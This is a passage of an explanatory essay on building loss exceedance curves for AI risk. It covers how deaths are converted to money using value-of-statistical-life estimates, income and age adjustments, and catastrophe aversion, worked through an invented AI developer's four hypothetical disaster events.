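# Putting deaths and irreversible harms on a monetary loss curve

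## What does a loss exceedance curve show, and why do deaths need converting?

A loss exceedance curve shows how likely losses in some period, usually a year, are to exceed each amount. Amounts of money run along the horizontal axis and probabilities up the vertical one. The curve never rises from left to right, because any year that costs more than $1 billion also costs more than $1 million. Insurers draw these curves for hurricanes, earthquakes and floods, and use them to set premiums, to decide how much capital to hold against a bad year and to choose how much cover to buy from other insurers. Researchers have begun to apply the method to artificial intelligence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim at claims of the form "there is an X% probability of more than $Y of cyber damage in a year", each of which is one point on a loss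 exceedance curve.

Deaths are difficult to plot on the curve because its loss axis is in dollars, and a death has no natural dollar value. Neither does the collapse of a government or the extinction of a species. To plot a death, someone must decide how many dollars it counts for.

### How the curve is built

The historical record contains too few great disasters to fill in a curve, so modellers simulate many years of losses. For each year, a computer randomly draws which events happen and what each one costs. The modeller adds up each year's losses, sorts the years from the largest total to the smallest, and plots the share of years with losses above each amount.

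*Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) gives an example with four simulated years. The first year has one event, which costs 100; the second has none; the third has two, which cost 500 and 300; and the fourth has one, which costs 100. The yearly totals are 100, 0, 800 and 100. Three years in four have some loss, so the curve starts at 75%. One year in four has a total loss above 100, so the curve drops to 25% at 100 and stays there until 800, where it drops to zero.

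Commercial models do the same thing with more years. In a table from *Combining Loss Metrics*, the modelling company Verisk's guide to reading its output, the 42nd-worst year has a loss of about 144.5 million and an exceedance probability of 0.42%, which implies 10,000 simulated years. Insurers often quote the reciprocal of that probability, called the return period, which here is 238 years.

The area under the curve is the expected loss, meaning the average over a great many years. To see why, give each of *n* simulated years a horizontal bar as long as its loss and 1/*n* high, and stack the bars with the longest at the bottom. The right-hand edge of the stack is the curve, and the area of the stack is the sum of all the losses divided by *n*. Homer and Li's example has an area of 100 × 75% plus 700 × 25%, which makes 250, and 250 is also the average of the four totals. For a yearly loss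 *L* the general statement is

E[*L*] = ∫₀^∞ P(*L* > *x*) d*x*.

Insurers also draw a second curve, for the largest single event in each year, and people often confuse the two. In Homer and Li's third year, the largest event costs 500 but the total is 800. The curves are the same only if no year can have more than one event. A company that wants to know what a whole year could cost needs the curve of yearly totals.

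### The same graph for deaths

The same steps applied to deaths instead of money give an F-N curve, where F is frequency and N is the number of deaths. *Societal Risk Assessment* (Pattenden, 2011) defines it as the frequency of N or more fatalities. The paper deals with stores of military explosives, where many possible accidents threaten many groups of people whose numbers change over time. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, aims to use such curves to compare fatal railway accidents with those on the roads and in the air.

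TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, builds a loss exceedance curve from two accidents that cannot both happen. The first would kill 10 people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. The second would kill 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of 10 or more deaths is therefore 1.1% a year, and the chance of 100 or more is 0.1%. The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths, 0.2 a year, and each accident contributes half.

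Engineers usually plot F-N curves on logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten, so that small and enormous accidents fit on one page. On these scales, the area under the curve no longer corresponds to expected loss, and the tail at the right-hand end, which shows the rare and very large losses, looks much smaller than it is.

The two kinds of curve can describe the same disasters and still not be comparable. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) ranks the tropical cyclones that struck the United States between 1851 and 2010 separately by deaths and by cost. The Galveston hurricane of 1900 killed the most people, at least 8,000. Hurricane Katrina, in 2005, ranks third by deaths and did at least $108 billion of damage, but neither ranking is enough to determine which disaster was worse.

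### Four invented events

Suppose an AI developer's systems could cause four kinds of disaster, which occur independently of one another. The money column counts the financial losses of everyone affected, not only the developer's.

| Event | Chance per year | Money lost | Deaths | Expected money loss per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $200 million | 0 | $20 million | 0 |
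| B | 2% | $500 million | 40 | $10 million | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1% | $20 billion | 5,000 | $20 million | 5 |
| D | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | 100 million | $100 million | 1,000 |
| All four | | | | $150 million | about 1,006 |

In money alone, this looks like a risk that a large company could tolerate. The expected loss is $150 million a year, and the chance of losing $1 billion or more in a year is about 0.1%. The money curve falls in steps, from an 11.9% chance of any loss to a 2.1% chance of more than $200 million and a 0.3% chance of more than $500 million. Most of that 0.3% comes from years in which A and B both happen and together cost $700 million. (A curve of the largest single event would leave out these combined losses and show 0.1%.) From $700 million to C's $20 billion, the curve is level at about 0.1%. Beyond about $21 billion only D is left, and the curve continues at 1 in 100,000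 out to $10 trillion. This last strip is almost too thin to draw but contains two thirds of the area under the curve.

Expected deaths are distributed even more unevenly. D accounts for 1,000 of the 1,006 deaths expected each year, although it has a 1% chance of happening even once in the next thousand years.

Assuming that events are independent slightly changes the total probability. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* gives an example in which at most one hurricane can strike in a year. The probabilities of the five hurricane categories should therefore add up to 9%, but the table combines them as if they were independent, which gives 8.73%. The error is harmless at this size but would matter more if the events were more likely.

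Events like D are also hard to estimate by simulation. A run of 10,000 years has about a 90% chance of containing no D, and the modeller would then report an expected loss of around $50 million and about six deaths a year. If D appears once, the same calculation gives more than $1 billion and 10,000 deaths a year. Both estimates are far from the true expected values. With only four events, we can calculate those values directly, but Murray and colleagues have to simulate because their models often contain tens of uncertain parameters. They concede that their method probably underestimates total risk when the tail is fat, meaning that a few huge outcomes carry much of the total, because their experts estimate a range for the average harm, which doesn't cover the full spread of possible harms. They recommend modelling tail risks separately.

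No record of past accidents could supply the figure of 1 in 100,000 either. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish frequency, the outcome of repeated trials, from probability, a measure of someone's state of knowledge. The figure for D can only be a probability in this sense. They also propose adding an entry to every list of scenarios for those nobody has thought of, with its own probability. The invented developer has left that entry out, and most real developers would be tempted to do the same.

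### Why put both on one axis?

One could keep the two curves separate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that general standards for risk management define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A money curve suits the first definition and an F-N curve the second. Where damage is of two types, such as loss of life and loss of property, Kaplan and Garrick replace the curve with a surface, whose height over any point is the probability that both types of damage exceed the amounts at that point. This doesn't require putting a monetary value on a death. For the invented developer, the chance of a year with more than $1 billion lost and more than 1,000 dead is about 0.1%.

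The surface cannot combine the scenarios into one total. A year with both A and B brings $700 million in losses and 40 deaths, which can't be added together because they are in different units.

Ranking runs into the same obstacle, though less often than one might expect. D is worst on both counts. C has the same expected money loss as A and kills people besides, so it ranks above A whatever a death is worth, provided that it is worth something. Only A and B are in doubt. A has the higher expected money loss, by $10 million a year, and B has 0.8 more expected deaths, so B is the worse risk if a death counts for more than $12.5 million and A is the worse if it counts for less. (This ranks events by their averages, which Kaplan and Garrick would think too crude. A and C both have an expected money loss of $20 million, one through a common nuisance and the other through a rare calamity, and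 they insist that the risk is the whole curve and not its mean.)

The need to convert deaths is clearest in budgeting, because budgets are already in money. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of D. It saves $50 million a year in expected financial losses, which is too little to justify its cost. It also prevents 500 expected deaths a year. On expected values, the safeguard is worth buying if each death counts for more than $1.9 million. A company that declines to name a figure still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard, and if it weighs expected costs against expected benefits, its decision implies an upper or lower bound on the figure.

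So the analyst needs an exchange rate, *v*, the number of dollars that one death counts for. With *M* for the money lost in a year and *N* for the number of deaths, the total loss is

*L* = *M* + *vN*.

If *v* were $1 million, event B would count as a loss of $540 million. Engineers often express all kinds of consequences in money, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes, and risk is then measured in money per year. The formula is simple because it assumes a lot, most importantly that *v* stays the same whether one person dies or 100 million do.

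The modeller must convert deaths to money before ranking the years, by computing *M* + *vN* for each simulated year and then sorting the totals. Multiplying the F-N curve by *v* and adding it to the money curve point by point gives the wrong answer. Verisk warns of the same error with natural disasters. The loss that hurricanes exceed with 1% probability, plus the loss that earthquakes exceed with 1% probability, is not the loss that the two together exceed with 1% probability. This is because each point on a curve of yearly totals belongs to a particular simulated year, and the hundredth-worst year for hurricanes need not be a bad one for earthquakes. Average annual losses from separate analyses can be added, as Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation of a catastrophe modelling platform, confirms. In the same way, the developer's expected total is $150 million plus about 1,006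 times *v*.

According to TU Delft, the best-known risk curve in civil engineering comes from a study of petrochemical tanks on soft ground in Tokyo Bay, whose owner had to convince a regulator that the design was safe enough. The graph compares the tanks with other engineering works and shows deaths and dollars along the same axis. Each number of deaths therefore lines up with a sum of money, and a reader may infer a price per death even if the engineers didn't mean to set one.

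### Price, compensation and liability

Three different amounts of money attach to a death, and only the first can serve as *v* in a curve that counts everyone's losses.

The first is the price of a risk. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $50 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $5 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $5 million the value of a statistical life. The name is misleading because no one in the group has offered to die for $5 million, and no one knows whose death the money would prevent. TRL's *Re-valuation of the Cost of Road Accident Casualties* records that since 1988 Britain's transport ministry has considered what people would pay to reduce their risk of being killed on the road when valuing road deaths.

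Survivors receive compensation after a death, when the person who died is known. The amount commonly depends on the survivors' circumstances, such as the income they have lost. The death of a retired person who lived alone may lead to very little compensation, though that person might have paid as much as anyone to avoid the risk.

Liability is what the law makes the company pay. It can be zero if a court finds that the company was not at fault or that no one can prove what caused the deaths. It can also exceed the family's loss if the court adds punitive damages.

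Confusing these amounts distorts the curve. If the developer's accountants have included $40 million of payments to bereaved families in the $500 million for event B, then adding *vN* counts the same 40 deaths twice. The payments are also transfers, which leave the company poorer and the families richer by the same sum, while the deaths are a loss to everyone concerned. Using liability to convert deaths into dollars understates the loss, most of all in the tail. A company can pay no more than its assets and insurance cover, so its liability for the 100 million deaths in event D could come to a few hundred dollars per death.

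## How do governments put a price on a statistical death?

A company that needs a value for *v* can borrow one from a government. Public agencies have to decide how much to spend on crash barriers, cleaner air and safer medicines, and many of them do it with a value of a statistical life, or VSL. The definition is a division:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the risk of death.

If people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, dividing $142 by 0.00001 gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million. Britain's government calls its version the value of a prevented fatality, which is a better name. The figure is a rate, like a price per tonne, and it applies to small changes in risk.

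### What the price depends on

Economists derive the VSL from expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome's utility by its probability. Let *p* be someone's chance of dying this year and *w* their wealth. The utility of that wealth is *u*ₐ(*w*) if they live and *u*_d(*w*) if they die. *u*_d(*w*) need not be zero, because people care what their heirs receive. Expected utility is (1 − *p*)*u*ₐ(*w*) + *p* *u*_d(*w*).

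A small cut in *p* raises expected utility by the size of the cut times *u*ₐ − *u*_d. A small payment lowers it by the size of the payment times the expected usefulness of a dollar. The most the person would pay is the amount at which the gain and the loss cancel out, and dividing that payment by the cut in risk gives

VSL = [*u*ₐ(*w*) − *u*_d(*w*)] / [(1 − *p*)*u*ₐ′(*w*) + *p* *u*_d′(*w*)].

The numerator is the difference in utility between being alive and being dead. The denominator is the expected marginal utility of wealth, which is the utility of one more dollar averaged over the chances of living and dying. Dividing the numerator by the denominator converts utility into dollars.

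For example, if *u*ₐ is *w* raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1, and *u*_d is zero, the VSL is *w*/[*a*(1 − *p*)]. Someone with $2 million of lifetime wealth and an *a* of 1/7 has a VSL of about $14 million, seven times that wealth. The VSL can exceed their wealth because they never pay it all at once, but only pay for small reductions in risk, such as $140 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

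In this case, doubling a person's wealth doubles the VSL, mostly because a dollar matters less to richer people, so they will pay more for the same safety. Their higher VSL doesn't imply that their lives are better or that they want more strongly to stay alive, though people often read the figures that way.

### Wages, surveys and house prices

Economists can't observe utility, so they estimate the payment directly. One method uses the extra pay people get for dangerous work. An economist writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics assigned each of 126,225 full-time workers the death rate for their industry and occupation. Among otherwise similar workers, he estimated that each extra death per 100,000 workers a year was associated with 3.95 cents more in hourly pay. Over 2,000 hours that is $79 a year per worker, so 100,000 workers together get $7.9 million more for one additional expected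 death.

Replacing pay with its logarithm in the equation changed the estimate by $2 million, to $9.9 million, for the same workers and death rates. In an Australian study by Reynolds and colleagues, the choice of model changed the estimate from 9.7 million to 34.9 million Australian dollars.

The main bias in wage studies comes from not knowing how much danger a worker faces, or thinks they face. In American construction, 0.6 office workers per 100,000 die at work each year, against 21.6 of those who drive and move materials, so an average for the whole industry is wrong for nearly everyone in it. Random errors of this kind usually pull the estimate down. Better records of deaths have reduced them, but dangerous jobs also tend to be dirty, noisy or remote, and an analyst who can't measure these things will mistake pay for discomfort for pay for risk. That error pushes the estimate up. Wage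 studies also leave out children, retired people and slow diseases, as OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* points out. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy.)

The values also differ between groups of workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics article lists an estimate of $11.0 million for workers born in the United States and $6.6 million for immigrants, in 2012 dollars. We can't tell from the extra pay alone whether immigrants care less about staying alive, have fewer jobs to choose from, or know less about the dangers.

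Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers can ask anyone about any cause of death. They might ask people to imagine living in a city of 10,000 where a new safety measure would prevent one death a year, and to say the most they would pay for it. In other surveys, people choose among several programmes with different costs and risks.

The main bias here is that the payment is hypothetical, so people may not pay what they say they would. They also find tiny probabilities hard to think about. If they offer $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the same $50 to remove a risk of 2 in 100,000, the VSL falls from $5 million to $2.5 million only because the question changed. Careful researchers test for this, as Alolayan and colleagues did in a survey of Kuwaiti citizens. They found values of $18 million to $32 million, which they attributed mainly to high incomes.

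A few studies measure what people spend on safety as consumers. Bishop and colleagues compared American house prices in places with different death rates. They found that by moving, a 67-year-old could reduce their yearly risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for less than $3,453 a year, which implies a VSL below $3.5 million. For an 87-year-old, the cost was under $629, which implies a VSL below $0.63 million. Both values are far below estimates from studies of wages and cars.

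### Pooling 277 studies

The largest attempt to combine these scattered results is the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, which brings together more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. Its recommended values use only studies from 2009 onwards, on the grounds that newer studies have better methods and are closer to people's present circumstances. For those years, the researchers found 1,561 records, removed the duplicates, checked the rest by hand and kept 156 studies, according to the OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*.

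They then dropped the most extreme estimates. Among the recent surveys, removing 1.4% of the estimates lowered the average from $60 million to $7.3 million.

OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* explains how the researchers averaged the remaining estimates, giving more weight to precise ones. Their statistical model also allows for chance in who took part and for differences between estimates in the same study, between studies, and between methods such as surveys and wage comparisons. This stops a study that reports dozens of estimates from dominating the average.

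The last step adjusts for income, since the people in the studies may be richer or poorer than the population they represent. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* lists the adjusted values. All amounts below are in millions of 2022 dollars.

| Countries | Average from the studies | 95% confidence interval | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.2 | 5.4 to 8.9 | 8.5 |
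| European Union | 7.6 | 6.4 to 8.9 | 8.4 |
| OECD members | 7.1 | 5.4 to 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Low- and middle-income countries | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.5 | about 1 |
| World | 5.5 | 3.7 to 7.2 | 2.7 |

The world value drops by half because most of the studies come from rich countries and most people don't live in them.

The table's narrow confidence intervals don't account for publication bias, which may be the largest source of error. Researchers and journals may hold back results that look implausible, such as a negative value for safety, which would make the published average too high. Doucouliagos and colleagues, whose work the OECD cites, found that correcting for this cuts the average from wage studies by 70% to 80%. Masterman and Viscusi found a 90% cut for surveys, which would reduce $7.1 million to $0.7 million. The OECD included unpublished work to reduce the problem but made no correction, because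 the statistical tests rely on doubtful assumptions and no official guidance that it knows of makes such a correction. That choice is defensible, but the true average could lie well outside the table's intervals.

The OECD's recommended value for its members has also risen since its previous report, in 2012. The old value would be $4.6 million after adjusting for inflation and income growth, and the new one is $7.1 million, over 50% higher. The OECD attributes the rise to different data and better statistics.

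### The official values

American agencies choose their own values for a statistical life. In 2003, the White House's budget office told them that academic studies had found values between $1 million and $10 million, but it didn't tell them which to use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million in 2025 dollars, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump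 Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) reports that the EPA stopped putting a money value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles in January 2026.

These figures differ partly because agencies start from different studies and partly because they update their values differently. The Department of Transportation settled its method in 2013 and has since raised the result every year in line with prices and real incomes. Its value rose 56%, from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, without any new evidence of what people will pay for safety.

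The value also depends on the method used to estimate it. The Department of Transportation's value for 2022 was $12.5 million, while the OECD recommends $8.5 million for the United States. The department relies on wage studies, and the OECD combines them with surveys. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* reports regressions in which surveys that ask people directly what they would pay give values around $2 million lower than wage studies do.

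These differences are large enough to change how the AI developer in the invented example ranks its risks. Event B is a worse risk than event A if a death counts for more than $12.5 million. The Department of Transportation's value is above that threshold and the EPA's is below it. Neither agency had AI in mind when it chose its value, yet the developer's ranking depends on which agency's value it uses.

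### Children and old people

A single VSL counts the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old as equal losses. Some economists prefer to value years of life. If each remaining year is worth the same amount, *Y*, to a person who expects to live *T* more years, then

VSL = *Y*/(1 + *r*) + *Y*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *Y*/(1 + *r*)ᵀ,

where *r* is the discount rate, the percentage by which a year of life counts for less each year that it lies in the future.

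To get *Y*, an analyst usually starts with a VSL and spreads it over the remaining years of life. Suppose the average person in the studies has 40 years left and a VSL of $14.2 million. Without discounting, each year is worth $355,000, so the death of a person with 10 years left is valued at $3.6 million and that of a child with 75 years left at $26.6 million. With a 3% discount rate, each year is worth about $614,000, and the two deaths are valued at $5.2 million and $18.2 million. Discounting lowers the value of the child's death by more than $8 million, although the discount rate has nothing to do with how much anyone would pay for the child's safety.

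Neither a constant value per year of life nor a single VSL fits the evidence well. In a wage study listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics article, Aldy and Viscusi estimated a VSL of $5.0 million for workers aged 18 to 24, $12.8 million for those aged 35 to 44 and $4.6 million for those aged 55 to 62. If every year of life were worth the same, the youngest workers should have had the highest value. Other studies find no effect of age, and the OECD recommends against adjusting for it. HHS (2021) uses one VSL in its main estimates, but when a rule largely affects the very young or the very old, its analysts should also test the result with a constant value per quality-adjusted life-year, which counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health.

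Whether to adjust the value of a death for age is more settled politically than empirically. In 2003 the EPA tried valuing the deaths of people over 70 at 37% less than other deaths. After heavy criticism, Congress prohibited federal agencies from adjusting for age in this way, according to the OECD.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and cots, made the opposite adjustment in April 2024, when it issued guidance that doubled the value for people under 18 to $26 million for use in sensitivity tests. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the commission objects that the doubling rested on four surveys, two of them from outside the United States, with samples such as parents in Milan and Orlando. The surveys covered cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning,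 but not accidents with products. Some of the differences between children and adults were small enough to be due to chance. The commission also objects that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday, and that doubling it could look like a way of inflating the benefits of regulation.

These are good objections to the number two, but they don't show that the right number is one. The OECD deliberately collected only studies of how adults value risks to themselves, so applying its values to children is also a guess. The commission's other reasons were legal and administrative. It wanted to match other agencies, reduce the risk of losing in court, and follow White House guidance from which it had earlier considered itself exempt.

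### Injuries and lost earnings

Most disasters injure more people than they kill. Injuries are usually put on the same scale as deaths by counting each as a fraction of a death. One way to choose the fraction is to compare the quality-adjusted life-years lost. If an injury takes away a fifth of someone's quality of life for 40 years, the loss is eight quality-adjusted life-years. If death would have taken 40 from the same person, the injury counts as a fifth of a death, or about $2.8 million at $14.2 million per death.

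Suppose event B killed 40 people and left 400 others with injuries that each counted as a tenth of a death. The developer would have to enter 80 deaths in its calculation instead of 40. Leaving injuries out therefore biases the curve downwards, probably most for events that injure far more people than they kill.

Researchers can also directly measure willingness to pay to avoid an illness. They divide the payment by the reduction in the chance of falling ill, as they do for a death. Huang and colleagues did this in Beijing by asking people to choose between programmes that reduced the risks of both illness and death. The OECD recommends valuing illness separately, then adding that value and the cost of treatment to the value of the deaths, but warns that it is easy to count the same suffering twice.

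Before willingness to pay became common, analysts often valued a death by the earnings it cut off. Someone on $60,000 a year with 25 years of work ahead would count for $1.5 million before discounting, about a tenth of the Department of Transportation's value, and a pensioner would count for nothing. The method measures lost economic output and leaves out everything else people value about being alive. In *The Use of Average Damages*, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judges that the method has no good foundation in welfare theory.

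### Rich countries and poor ones

If willingness to pay rises with income, it will differ between countries. To transfer a value from country *i* to country *j*, analysts usually use

VSL*ⱼ* = VSL*ᵢ* × (*yⱼ*/*yᵢ*)^ε,

where *y* is income per person and ε is the income elasticity, meaning the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The OECD finds an elasticity of about 1 when it compares countries, so a country with half the income gets half the VSL. It suggests also trying 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones.

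With an elasticity of 1, the OECD values a statistical death at $19.2 million in Luxembourg and about $240,000 in Tanzania, so one death in Luxembourg counts the same as 80 in Tanzania. With the alternative elasticities, the values fall to $12.1 million and $127,000.

The best-known fight over such numbers took place in 1995, while the IPCC was preparing its second report on climate change. Economists including David Pearce of University College London had written a chapter on the costs of global warming. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that they valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. Kamal Nath, India's environment minister, called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory" in a letter to other governments. He also rejected the idea that the value of a life should depend on income, according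 to a copy of the letter submitted by the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group. That July in Geneva, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the chapter's summary and asked for one value for everyone, preferably the higher one.

David Pearce refused to change it. He accepted that a common value might be legitimate, but said that the IPCC had not asked for one, that averaging would barely alter the conclusions, and that valuing every life at the highest figure had no scientific basis. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute thought the values did affect the conclusions. By his account, the chapter put the damage from doubled carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of the world's output, slightly less than the cost of preventing it, so governments could have concluded that it was cheaper to do nothing. He also pointed out that the economists valued lives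 in poor countries as if people there would stay poor, while other parts of the IPCC's work assumed that they would grow richer and emit more.

The IPCC's third report offered a compromise in which analysts apply an average VSL to everyone, and it cited an estimate of about $1 million for the world. The average need not match anyone's willingness to pay, but it can be derived in a principled way. If each country's VSL is the same multiple *k* of its income *y*, an analyst can weight each person's dollars by *ȳ*/*y*, where *ȳ* is average income, because a dollar matters more to the poor. The weighted value of a death is then *ky* × *ȳ*/*y* = *kȳ*, which is the same everywhere. For consistency, the analyst should weight financial losses in the same way, so a burnt house in a poor country would also count for more than its market price, and the horizontal axis would no longer show ordinary dollars.

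Governments and researchers still haven't settled on one approach. The OECD recommends national values by default, even for policies that affect many countries, but accepts a common value in some cases, such as European Union policies or policies on air pollution and climate. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) offer interim values for health projects in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, for use until the World Health Organization updates its methods. They also tell analysts to show how the benefits and costs fall on different populations, because the values depend on income.

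There is a good case for national values when the people at risk also pay for the protection. If Tanzania's government spent $14 million of taxpayers' money to prevent each road death, it would have to take money from clinics and food that Tanzanians want more. But people put at risk by a foreign AI company aren't buying safety with their own money, so a more natural measure is their willingness to accept, the least they would take to bear the risk. The values would still be unequal, because poor people might accept little for a small risk for the same reason that they would pay little to avoid it. A single value for all countries therefore has to be justified by an ethical argument rather than by better surveys.

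For the invented developer, the choice matters most when the victims all live in one place. The 5,000 deaths in event C would add $96 billion to the $20 billion of financial losses if all the victims lived in Luxembourg, but only $1.2 billion if they all lived in Tanzania. At the OECD's world value, the deaths would add $13.5 billion in either country.

If Event D killed people in every country in proportion to population, national values would average out to roughly the world value, so either approach would give about the same total. But suppose most of the 100 million victims lived in low- and middle-income countries. The safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and prevents 500 expected deaths is worth buying if a death is valued at more than $1.9 million. It is therefore worth buying at the world value of $2.7 million, but not at the $1 million that the OECD recommends for those countries.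 This comparison sets aside whether a price for small risks can apply to so many deaths at once.

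## Does the price per death hold when many people die at once?

The value of a statistical life applies only to small risks. If someone would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, we can't multiply by 100,000 to find what they would pay to escape certain death. At $14.2 million each, the 100 million deaths in event D would count as a loss of $1,420 trillion, more than ten times what the world produces in a year. Whether that figure makes sense depends on how large a risk each person faces and on whether it matters that the victims die together. A disaster can raise one of these problems without the other.

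### Large risks to one person

The person in the previous section's example has $2 million, a utility equal to wealth to the power 1/7 if they live and zero if they die, and a VSL of about $14 million. Suppose that they face a risk of death *x* and no other. The most they would pay to remove it, *P*, leaves them exactly as well off as taking the chance:

(*w* − *P*)¹ᐟ⁷ = (1 − *x*)*w*¹ᐟ⁷, so *P* = *w*[1 − (1 − *x*)⁷].

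If they were safe and someone wanted to impose the same risk on them, the least they would accept, *C*, is given by

(1 − *x*)(*w* + *C*)¹ᐟ⁷ = *w*¹ᐟ⁷, so *C* = *w*[1/(1 − *x*)⁷ − 1].

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay | Least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $140 | $140 | $140 |
| 1 in 100 | $140,000 | $136,000 | $146,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.4 million | $1.04 million | $2.18 million |
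| 1 in 2 | $7 million | $1.98 million | $254 million |
| Certain death | $14 million | $2 million | No sum is enough |

For small risks the three amounts are about the same, so economists can use one VSL for all of them. For large risks, willingness to pay can't exceed the person's wealth, while willingness to accept grows without limit because the person can only use the money if they survive. Multiplying the VSL by a large risk therefore overstates willingness to pay and understates willingness to accept.

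The pattern doesn't depend on the power of 1/7. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, get it from a simpler function, in which utility equals wealth *w* if the person lives and zero if they die. Someone with a chance *s* of surviving must be paid *xw*/(*s* − *x*) to accept an extra risk *x* of dying, and this payment grows without limit as *x* approaches *s*.

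A disaster can kill many people even when each person's risk of dying in it is small. The world has about 8 billion people, so if event D could strike anywhere, each person's chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 8 million a year. At the OECD's world value of $2.7 million per death, removing that risk is worth about 34 cents a year to each person, or $2.7 billion in total. This is an ordinary use of the VSL, so the expected loss from D is as sound as any other figure based on it. The corresponding point on the loss axis, $270 trillion, is harder to interpret because nobody could pay that much. It is best read as the $2.7 billion divided by D's probability of 1 in 100,000.

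The calculation changes if people know who is in danger. Suppose D would cause the same number of deaths as before, but could kill only the inhabitants of one country of 100 million people, and they learned it was about to happen. Together they could pay no more than everything they own to prevent it, and no payment would persuade them to accept it.

John Broome raised this problem, now known as Broome's paradox, in 1978. A construction project that will kill one unknown worker can pass a cost-benefit test, because each worker would accept a modest sum for a small risk. If everyone knew which worker would die, that worker might demand infinite compensation, and the project would fail the test. In Hammitt and Treich's simple model, the average expected utility of the people affected is the same in both cases. Only the sum of money changes, so the paradox comes from a fault in the monetary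 measure rather than a difference in the harm.

Real disasters usually fall in between. Hammitt (2020) notes in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* that a VSL of $10 million makes preventing 100,000 deaths in the United States worth $1 trillion. He thinks this may be too high, partly because the reductions in risk were not small. But 100,000 deaths are an average risk of about 1 in 3,300 per American, which would barely change the price for the person in the table. The correction matters more for groups at much higher risk, such as the very old.

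### One disaster or many accidents

Event D kills an expected 1,000 people a year. A hazard that killed 1,000 people at random around the world every year would give each person the same chance of dying as D does. Someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to pay more to eliminate one than the other. If D is worse, it must be because people care about others, or because it affects society in ways that individual chances of death don't reflect.

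Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion by comparing risks with the same expected number of deaths. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the risk with the less spread-out distribution, which has fewer years with no deaths and fewer with very many, while a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the more spread-out one. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral between such risks because it multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL), however the deaths cluster.

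It can be reasonable either to avoid or to prefer a risk that people will die together. The US President and Vice President don't fly together, so that one crash can't kill both. The economist Thomas Schelling considered a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which. He thought they should all take the same aircraft. Each person's chance of surviving is the same however they split up, but flying together makes it much less likely that some will be left to mourn the others.

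A simple way to build either attitude into the curve is to count an event with *N* deaths as a loss of

*v* × *N*ᵃ.

Deaths in a single event can be weighted by raising their number to a power *a*. If *a* is 1, an event with 1,000 deaths counts as much as 1,000 separate deaths. If *a* is 2, it counts as much as a million, and if *a* is 0.5, only about 32. Rheinberger and Treich describe a proposal by Bohnenblust and Slovic to convert the expected weighted number of deaths into a monetary loss by multiplying it by the value of a statistical life (VSL).

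The exponent *a* can change how the developer ranks its risks. Event C kills 125 times as many people as event B but is 20 times less likely, so on deaths alone C is the worse risk only when *a* is above about 0.62.

The modeller must raise each event's deaths to the power *a* before adding up the year's losses, so with any exponent other than 1, the modeller must also decide what counts as one event. Suppose that an AI system fails in ten cities on the same day and kills 500 people in each. With an exponent of 2, the failure counts as much as 25 million separate deaths if it is one event, but only 2.5 million if it is ten.

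### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

A regulator might want both to spread risks evenly and to avoid disasters with many deaths. Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these two aims conflict if the regulator judges outcomes only by the number of deaths.

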